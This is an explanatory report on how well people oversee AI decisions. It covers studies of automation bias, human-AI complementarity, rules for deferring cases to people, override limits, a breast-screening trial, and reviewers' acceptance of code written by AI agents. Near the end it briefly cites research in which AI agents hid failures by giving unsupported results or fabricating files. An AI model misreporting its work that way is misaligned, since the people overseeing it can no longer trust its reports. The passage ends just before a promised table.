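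Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not fall significantly. Tiredness or harder recordings are therefore less likely to explain the drop.

Each sound had only two possible labels, so in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants were right exactly when they rejected its answer. They rejected 58 per cent of its wrong answers and accepted 42 per cent. In the first block they made the opposite mistake and rejected right answers. The AI labelled about nine sounds in ten correctly and the participants about eight, so they must have rejected between 10 per cent of its right answers (if they never caught its one error) and 21 per cent (if they always did).

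Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The decline was hard to see at first, perhaps because it changed how often they disagreed with the AI by too little. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. On average, she would disagree with it on 2.6 sounds out of ten in the first block, 4.4 in the second and 5 in the third. A difference of two sounds in ten could easily be chance. In the last block she would disagree on eight, which is hard to miss unless she has begun to doubt what she hears.

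The AI was always wrong, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100 per cent by reversing its answers. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell by the third block, while trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to question themselves rather than the machine.

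The trial has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants described as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. Participants had no patient to examine and little information beyond the recording. Few real systems go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

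### Errors that nobody could see

The physicians could hear the evidence that the AI was wrong, but participants in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) may have been unable to see the largest errors. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American school students had done in a maths test. They chose between an algorithm's recommendations and another person's, which the researchers had selected to be equally accurate. Participants who had to submit the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Being able to adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points.

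The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. People who could adjust missed the true result by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who could not. They also adjusted badly wrong recommendations less often than the others, changing 60 per cent of those that were at least 26 percentiles out and 64 per cent of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust, they moved the badly wrong ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3.

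Sele and Chugunova see automation bias in another result. Participants adjusted the algorithm's recommendations as often as the other person's, but by about 0.9 percentiles less. That difference is tiny next to the average error of 18 percentiles. Participants neglected large errors from both sources, probably for a simpler reason. They had the same nine facts about each student as the algorithm. If a student from a promising background with good study plans did badly for reasons outside the profile, both the algorithm and the person checking it would predict a good result. Participants also received no feedback to show them where the recommendations went wrong.

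If an organisation adds a reviewer to catch the worst mistakes, it matters why she might miss them, because the solutions differ. Greater vigilance can help when a doctor misses a murmur that she could have heard. It won't help when an algorithm fails to predict a student's bad result because nothing in the profile suggests it. A reviewer can catch that error only if she has information that the algorithm lacks.

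### Fair and discriminatory advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether reviewers would stop an AI from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. They earned more if the applicant they chose for a job had done well at adding numbers, or if the applicant they chose for a loan had returned more of the money lent in a game.

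About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told people who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, but not very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following either model every time.

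This weak influence still changed who got the jobs and loans. People deciding alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

The results only partly fit Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the useful advice, but they also let the generic model shift their choices against women, even after a warning that it might. A manager who saw only how often they disagreed with the model would probably have concluded that they were thinking for themselves. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

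### Explanations and confidence figures

Explaining how a machine reached its answer may do little to stop reviewers from accepting wrong ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased AI. They were accurate 61.7 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures were below their accuracy without any AI.

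The Commission experiment suggests the same, although it had no group that used a model without explanations. Its screens showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so anyone using the generic model could see when a woman lost points for her gender.

Spatola, drawing on an analysis from Stanford, writes that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a reason to look closely. A driver can quickly check a claim that a road is closed, but a clinician shown which areas of a scan influenced an AI's diagnosis still has to read the scan herself to know whether the diagnosis is right.

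A confidence figure for each case could show reviewers which answers to check, provided that the figure is lower when the machine is wrong. The heart-sound participants had only a general accuracy figure, which was too high for the first block and became more misleading with each later block. Figures for individual cases can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may make a wrong prediction with high confidence when it meets an unfamiliar kind of case. Displaying that confidence would make the error harder to catch. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators but did not test them.

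### Forming a view first

If a reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the machine's, the machine's answer can't anchor her first judgement. In the heart-sound trial, judging first made no difference overall, but it appeared to reduce accuracy in the last block, where the AI was always wrong. In that block, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Anyone who changed a first answer to agree with the AI was giving up a correct one.

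Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that trainee teachers were misled less often when they made their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice. The trainees, at a Chinese university, read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Each scenario came with an AI recommendation, and half of the recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first gave the correct plan and reason 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, and the difference was not significant.

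The tasks may explain the different results. In one of Yan's scenarios, a quiet pupil takes notes and finishes her work, and the misleading advice is that her silence means she is not engaged. A teacher who has already noticed the notes can see that the advice leaves them out. A physician who hears a faint murmur and then reads the label "normal" has no reasoning to check. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their participants and in how often the AI was wrong. Yan studied students at one university, did not preregister the analysis, and relied on a panel of seven experts to define the correct answers.

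Whether judging first is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI is right. In Yan's data, judging first gained 16 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost 1 point when the advice was good. On those figures, it would help overall unless the AI was right more than about 94 per cent of the time. But the confidence interval for good advice runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 12. With a loss of 12, judging first would help overall only if the AI was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Judging first also takes longer, although Schlicker and colleagues note that it may help people keep their skills.

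Training alone does not seem to stop people from accepting wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared the effects of erroneous and error-free advice on physicians with AI training. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians in what appears to be the same trial still followed wrong suggestions after 20 hours of such training.

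### Planting errors on purpose

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that organisations plant known errors among the cases reviewers see and measure how many the reviewers catch. This would apply a laboratory method to ordinary work, where nobody otherwise knows which accepted answers were wrong. Neely offers it as a test for executives who rely on human review and cites no trial of it.

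Measuring how well a reviewer catches planted errors takes many cases. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. The organisation also has to count how often she rejects right answers, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It must also remove the planted errors she misses before they reach a patient or customer.

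Planted errors might also give reviewers practice at catching mistakes, which they rarely get when a machine is reliable. That would follow from Bainbridge's argument, but the benefit would depend on the planted errors resembling real ones. Practice at spotting misplaced decimal points may not help a reviewer spot a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

### Why judges seem to resist

The court studies suggest that over-reliance may be less of a problem outside the laboratory. Judges often overrode recommendations to detain defendants or demand cash bail, and in Dane County seeing the recommendation made little difference to how often the judge agreed with it.

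Elsewhere in the justice system, people rarely disagree with the machine. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites research on RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it predicts will reoffend actually do. Users might have reached many of the same assessments alone, but that level of agreement is high for a tool whose warnings are so often wrong.

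The way the assessments are presented may explain part of the contrast. RisCanvi gives its assessment first, and the user presses one button to validate it or another to modify it, without recording her own judgement. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied could decide from the report that came with the score.

Experts may also have firmer views. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. An AI correctly flagged every severe case. Without the AI, the cardiologists missed or misclassified 20.6 per cent of those cases, and with it they did only slightly better. Most of their errors were in a type of case that is hard to recognise, and they kept making these errors even when the AI pointed to the right diagnosis. But very experienced radiologists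 in the mammogram study followed many wrong suggestions, so expertise can't be the whole explanation.

Workload explains the court evidence less well. *MDEF-AI* cites research in which poor recommendations influenced clinicians more when they had more to think about, but bail judges are also busy and often override recommendations.

Better feedback may not be enough to stop people from accepting wrong answers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions. Participants in its experiments were not told whether the AI had passed any tests, and they may have assumed that it had.

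People who often override a tool may still rely on it too much. A judge could overrule a tool in half of all cases and still follow it in the cases where its answers were most wrong.

### The first case and the hundredth

Most of these experiments lasted a few dozen cases at most, while a doctor may use the same system for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with the possibility that people change as they use an algorithm.

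They separate the effect of receiving help for the first time from the effect of getting used to it, which they call habituation. The two add up to the overall effect of always having the algorithm rather than never having it:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

Suppose an AI raises the share of correct diagnoses by 8 percentage points when doctors first use it. After a year of constant use, they check its answers less, which lowers the share by 12 points. Doctors who always have the AI then do 4 points worse than doctors who never had it. Now suppose that in a trial, a coin toss decides for each case whether a doctor gets the AI's help, so she has it only half the time. If the loss grows in proportion to her past use and her unaided work doesn't change, she loses 6 points rather than 12.

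| Comparison | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|
| First use against no AI | +8 points |
| Coin toss for each case, after a year | +2 points |
| Always against never, after a year | −4 points |

Going by two of the three comparisons, a hospital would adopt a system that makes its doctors worse. A short experiment may also have the opposite bias and show harm that later disappears, if doctors need time to learn when the AI is reliable.

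Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference in performance between people who lose the algorithm after long use and people who never had it. A negative value would mean that using the algorithm had made people worse at working alone, as Bainbridge feared. To measure all of these effects, they propose a trial in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others either gain it or lose it at different times. Such a trial needs many participants because each comparison uses only some of them.

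The Dane County trial randomised, case by case, whether the judge received a recommendation, so the small effect on the judge's decisions could differ from the effect of giving a recommendation every time. The researchers found no sign that recommendations in earlier cases influenced later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an influence.

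## How to decide which cases go to the person and which to the machine

A reviewer can overturn right answers as well as miss wrong ones, so an organisation should find out whether pairing people with a machine helps before dividing cases between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

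The researchers expressed these gaps in standard deviations so that they could compare experiments with different scales. The pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above unaided people and 0.23 below the person or the machine alone, whichever did better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those gaps would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people working alone spotted the fakes with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help with 69 per cent. The pair was more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. If law or safety rules out letting the machine decide alone, the right comparison is with people alone. Otherwise, judged on accuracy, the pair is worth using only if it does better than the AI alone.

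The same experimenters used the same design to test bird identification. The AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people working with the AI 90 per cent. If people and AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. So in both tasks the pair could have done better than either partner alone, but only in the bird task did it do so. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

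Across the experiments, pairs beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger alone, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. A person who is stronger than the machine can keep most of her own answers and take a few good ones from it, but a weaker person has to give up most of hers, which many people won't do.

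McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, report a similar result from Hemmer and colleagues. People assisted by algorithms did best in 16 of 53 articles that compared them with people alone and algorithms alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier ones, and found that the gap remained. Pairs did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. An earlier result had given some reason to think that newer systems might close the gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

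Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the later analysis, about 9 per cent, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Because the analysis included only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used models that were out of date by October 2026. Pairs could do worse with stronger models, if the earlier pattern holds and people add least when the machine is better than they are.

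### Why the averages may be too gloomy

The typical experiment in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers and found that people usually had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Human–AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone when they got feedback (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly worse when they didn't (by 0.17), though either difference could be due to chance.

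The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs with explanations and feedback came out 0.30 ahead of the better partner, while pairs with explanations alone came out 0.31 behind. An explanation may help people only if they can find out afterwards whether it was good. But the 0.30 figure is based on 24 results, and no experiment randomly assigned who got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

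Some teams of a person and a machine do outperform both members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model each managed stock with the help of a conventional optimisation program. When the language model advised the person, the team scored about 10 per cent more than the better of the two did separately.

Results may also depend on how people and AI share the work. In the later analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they suggest testing this in future experiments because such tasks may differ in other ways. Their earlier analysis included only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, which averaged a gain of 0.22 standard deviations over the better of the two working alone, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. These findings concern dividing one task into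 parts, but an organisation can also assign whole cases to either a person or a machine.

### The deferral rule

Suppose there are 1,000 cases to decide, 800 clear and 200 unclear. A machine is right on 96 per cent of the clear cases and 66 per cent of the unclear ones, so alone it would get 768 + 132 = 900 right. A person is right on 85 per cent of both kinds, so alone she would get 850 right. If the machine decides the clear cases and the person decides the unclear ones, they get 768 + 170 = 938 right. That is 38 more than the machine would get alone, because the person is better at the unclear cases even though she is less accurate overall.

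Deferral works by comparing the two sides case by case. Let *M* be the expected loss if the machine decides a case, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake costs. Let *H* be the expected loss if the person decides it, and *c* the cost of her time. The case should go to the person when

*M* > *H* + *c*.

With invented prices of £100 for a mistake and £5 for a review, the rule gives these results:

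| Cases | *M* | *H* + *c* | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | £4 | £15 + £5 = £20 | Machine |
| Unclear, person right on 85% | £34 | £15 + £5 = £20 | Person |
| Unclear, person right on 62% | £34 | £38 + £5 = £43 | Machine |

The best division depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. If a mistake cost only £20, the machine should keep even the unclear cases when the person is right on 85 per cent of them, because its expected loss would be £6.80 per case, compared with £8 for the person, including the cost of the review.

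Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people as well. If the person gets only 62 per cent of the unclear cases right, as in the last row of the table, the split yields 768 + 124 = 892 correct answers, which is worse than leaving everything to the machine. You couldn't tell this from her overall record, because someone who is right on 62 per cent of the unclear cases and about 91 per cent of the clear ones still averages 85 per cent.

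The gain also depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the program sent her 200 randomly chosen cases, the machine would get 720 of the remaining 800 right and she would get 170 of hers right, for a total of 890.

### How a program learns when to ask

A common shortcut is to give the person the cases the machine is least sure of. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes this approach, selective prediction, as letting a system reject a prediction for a specified penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on how good the person is at such cases. Learning-to-defer methods also try to estimate how well the person would handle the case.

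*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) sets out one way to decide, using past cases that each include the facts, the true answer and the person's answer. The program uses these cases to learn a classifier, which answers cases, and a rejector, which decides when to hand one to the person. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the same set-up as giving the program one more possible answer, "ask the person". The penalty for choosing that answer can include one amount if the person is wrong and a fixed amount for consulting her.

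Counting mistakes directly gives a learning program little to work with, because a slight change in the program usually leaves the count as it was. The methods therefore minimise a smoother quantity, chosen so that with enough data it leads to the same decisions. In its simplest form, the program divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and "ask the person". If *p* is the share it gives to the true answer and *q* the share it gives to asking, its loss on a training case is

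−log *p* − *r* log *q*,

where *r* is 1 if the person was right on that case and 0 if she was wrong. To keep the loss low, the program has to give a large share to asking on the kinds of case she tends to get right.

With enough data, each choice's share becomes proportional to how often that choice is right. In unclear yes-or-no cases, the machine's preferred answer is right 66 per cent of the time, the other answer 34 per cent, and asking the person 85 per cent. Dividing each figure by their sum gives shares of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.46, so the program asks. In clear cases the shares are 0.52, 0.02 and 0.46, so it answers by itself. If the person is right in only 62 per cent of unclear cases, the share for asking falls to 0.38 and the share for the machine's preferred answer rises to 0.41, so the program answers those cases by itself too.

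Getting the data is the hard part. The program needs the person's answers to a large number of cases, many of which she would never see once the split was in place, and it needs to know how those cases turned out. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that research on these methods generally assumes this information is available, although experts' time is expensive, and proposes learning with a limited budget for consulting them.

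Once the split begins, *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes, there is generally no data on how well experts would have done on cases the program didn't send them. If the person gets better at a kind of case that the machine no longer sends her, the records won't show it. Her performance on the cases she receives may also change, since she now spends all day on difficult ones. When staff leave, a rule fitted to one planner's strengths may suit her successor badly. Researchers have begun to study how to defer to people who were not in the training data and how to handle conditions that change over time.

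### A division of work in Swedish breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites research showing that the second reading finds about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly one for every 2,300 second readings, in a specialty that is short of staff. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a machine could identify the women for whom a second reading was worth the time.

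An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist still read every examination, and the score determined how much human attention it received.

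The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading, between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main results:

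| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, and false alarms did not clearly increase. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Before the trial began, the researchers decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. So the procedure narrowly met that standard, but the trial doesn't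 establish that it reduces interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity may also benefit patients less than it appears to. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them did not help the patient. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

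MASAI compared a new procedure with an old one and had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of showing readers the scores and marks. All the reading took place at one hospital unit, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* quotes an expert who calls the restriction to Sweden a limitation. The evidence is still far stronger than for most ways of dividing work between people and machines, because the researchers randomised a large number of real cases and waited two years for the outcomes. Lund University reports that screening programmes in other parts of Europe have begun to introduce AI support.

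### Giving advice only where it changes decisions for the better

Some organisations are required by law or policy to have a person make every decision, but they can still choose when a machine makes a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess model a company whose hiring managers make the final choice, with an algorithm that can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. They assume a recommendation can only move a manager towards the recommended choice, so it has no effect if she would have made that choice anyway or if she ignores it. It helps if it moves her from a wrong choice to a right one, and does harm if it moves her from a right choice to a wrong one.

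An invented example with three groups of 100 applicants shows why advising on everyone can be a mistake:

| Applicants | Manager right alone | Algorithm right | Manager's response to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to her team | 90 | 80 | Follows it |
| Unfamiliar background | 55 | 75 | Follows it |
| She has a firm view | 70 | 75 | Ignores it |

The manager alone gets 215 decisions right, and the algorithm alone would get 230. If it advises her on all 300 applicants, she gets 80 + 75 + 70 = 225 right, because its advice makes her worse on the applicants her team knows. If it advises her only on those with an unfamiliar background, she gets 90 + 75 + 70 = 235 right, which is better than either could do alone.

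McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They randomly varied which algorithm gave the advice. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only where they were uncertain. People who used it made better decisions than either unaided people or the best algorithm on its own.

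To design such advice, a company needs to know how people respond to it, but many companies have data only on what their managers decide without help. For these companies, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on the mistakes people make alone, and assume that people are more willing to take advice where their own decisions are poor. That won't always be true, since the cardiologists who misread severe heart-valve disease kept making the same errors after an AI had pointed to the right diagnosis. People may also draw conclusions when the algorithm gives no advice, for instance that their own choice is acceptable, and their responses could change once they know the policy for giving advice.

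### Limiting the number of overrides

An organisation can also let people override the machine but limit how often. In Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, a caseworker has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. The default rule gives scarce housing to the household in greatest need, and she can give it instead to a household that would gain more from it. In each period she sees how much welfare an override would add. She should use one only if that gain is at least as large as what the override is expected to be worth later:

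threshold = *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1).

Here *τ* is the number of periods left, including the current one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total welfare she can expect over those periods. The threshold is the difference in *V* between entering the next period with *k* overrides and entering it with *k* − 1.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two days, and each day there is an even chance that overriding the machine would gain nothing. If she saves the override for tomorrow, she can expect half the average worthwhile gain, so she should use it today only if it would gain more than that. Now compare two offices where worthwhile gains average 10, which makes her threshold 5. In the first office, worthwhile gains always lie between 8 and 12, so she should take the first one that comes along. In the second, nine in ten are 2 and one in ten is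 82, so on the first day she should pass up a gain of 2, even though she will usually end that day with the override unused. Doubling every gain would also double the threshold, so she would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that a sensible caseworker's override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit part of the model. Caseworkers overrode the usual rule to assign people to a type of housing more often when places of that type had recently opened up. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from past decisions, and they present the patterns as descriptive.

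They did not test whether imposing a limit improves decisions. A limit might have helped the sales planners by making them save their changes for weeks when they knew something important, since their large adjustments tended to improve forecasts and their small ones often did harm. But in the model the caseworker knows exactly what each override would gain, whereas the weaker bail judges were confident about facts that predicted little. A judge like that could use a limited number of overrides on the wrong defendants. A fixed limit is also a poor fit for safety decisions, because a nurse who had used up her overrides for the week would have to let a dangerous prescription through.

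### When a mistake could cost a life

Some human-factors researchers hold that a machine should take over all or part of a high-stakes decision only when it is clearly better at it than a skilled person, not just slightly better, as the deferral rule allows. They worry about machines that are reliable enough for people to stop checking them but still make errors that need catching. People stay alert when a tool is obviously unreliable, and their inattention does little harm when the tool hardly ever fails.

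These researchers would rather divide a decision into parts than have a person oversee all of it. At a border, a machine that is better than officers at matching faces to passports could do that part alone, while officers question travellers and search luggage. The officers would not review the match and might not even see it. In the example with 1,000 cases, the machine might qualify to decide the clear cases alone, because it is right on 96 per cent of them and the person on 85 per cent, but it would not qualify for the unclear ones.

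A strict version of this demand would rule out some useful help. The AI that identified birds was worse at it than the people it advised, but together they did much better than either alone. The researchers allow for such cases, while still urging caution, when a tool has information that people lack and is unreliable enough that people stay on their guard. The demand makes more sense as a condition for letting a machine decide without review than for letting it advise.

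### How authority affects effort

The deferral rule treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but her accuracy depends on how hard she works, which depends on what she gets to decide. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), whose model McLaughlin and Spiess cite, consider how the effort required affects people's use of algorithmic help. An organisation may want to leave a decision to a person partly to give her a reason to find out the facts. Aghion and Tirole similarly argued that subordinates investigate harder when their boss can't overrule them.

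Suppose the person with the 200 unclear cases knows that the machine's answer will stand unless she objects. She reads half the files properly and accepts the machine's answer on the rest. She gets 85 of her hundred right and the machine gets 66 of the other hundred right, so the total is 768 + 151 = 919 right answers instead of 938. If the organisation withholds the machine's answer and leaves all 200 decisions to her, she needs to read every file to decide properly. But she could still guess, or use her full authority for her own ends. To know the effect on accuracy, the organisation has to measure her work under the arrangement it intends to use.

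### Measuring, splitting and checking again

Before dividing cases, an organisation needs to have the person and the machine answer the same ones without seeing each other's answers, then compare both sets of answers with what happened. It should do this for each kind of case it might treat differently. As with planted errors, a small test can mislead. If the person gets 17 of 20 unclear cases right, her true accuracy could still be below the machine's 66 per cent.

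The organisation can then test the split produced by the deferral rule on a random sample of cases, while the rest go through the old process. The number of cases needed depends on how large an improvement it expects. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90 to 93.8 per cent, as in the example, it would need about 800 cases in each group. It should also record how long the reviews take and which kinds of mistake each process produces, since two processes with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm.

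Once the split is in use, the ordinary records become misleading. The machine is right on 96 per cent of its cases and the person on 85 per cent of hers, so a manager might conclude that she is less accurate and give her cases to the machine, which would get only 66 per cent of them right. To keep the comparison fair, the organisation can keep recording the machine's answers on her cases and send her a random sample of the machine's cases. In a sample of 40 clear cases a month, it would expect one or two machine errors, or five or six if the machine's accuracy on those cases fell from 96 to 86 per cent. A slower decline would take several months to detect.

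Any change to the machine, the staff or the mix of cases is a reason to measure again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial mammography system on past examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. In a programme that sends only top scores to a second radiologist, the update would halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist reads. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of the interval cancers, so the update would not help with those.

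## Whether people accept the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and can take actions such as editing files or sending messages. It delivers more than the breast-screening software, which gave radiologists a score and marked a few areas on an image. If the tyre factory had an agent, it might draw up the week's schedule, email three suppliers and change two orders before the planner looked at anything.

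When an agent does a whole job for a planner, she has more to review, and the work can be wrong in more ways. Its schedule may be sound while one of its emails gives the wrong date. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 50 right only about 60 per cent of the time. The planner also has no answer of her own to compare with the agent's. A physician can classify a heart sound before she sees the machine's label, but the planner would have to do the whole job herself to form her own answer first.

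An agent's report of its work may not help the person reviewing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files.

### Code that engineers merge

Much of the evidence comes from software companies, which keep good records. A programmer or an agent submits a change as a pull request. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for revisions, reject it or approve it. Merging adds the change to the shared code. A merge doesn't always mean that people accepted the agent's work as written, because somebody may have altered it before submitting it or during the review.

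According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. These figures are self-reported, and they don't measure how much of Claude's code engineers accept. If Claude writes 400 lines and engineers merge only 80 of them, along with 20 lines they wrote by hand, Claude has written 80 per cent of the merged code even though the engineers rejected 80 per cent of what it wrote.

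*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an acceptance rate. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. Developers merged AI-authored requests about as often as other requests of similar size from the same developer in the same month.

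If reviewers were letting bad code through, developers would probably have to undo more of it later. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of the total. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that reverts miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be easy to maintain.

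People were checking much less of the code by then. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by the end, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Applying the reported review rates to those totals gives approximate counts:

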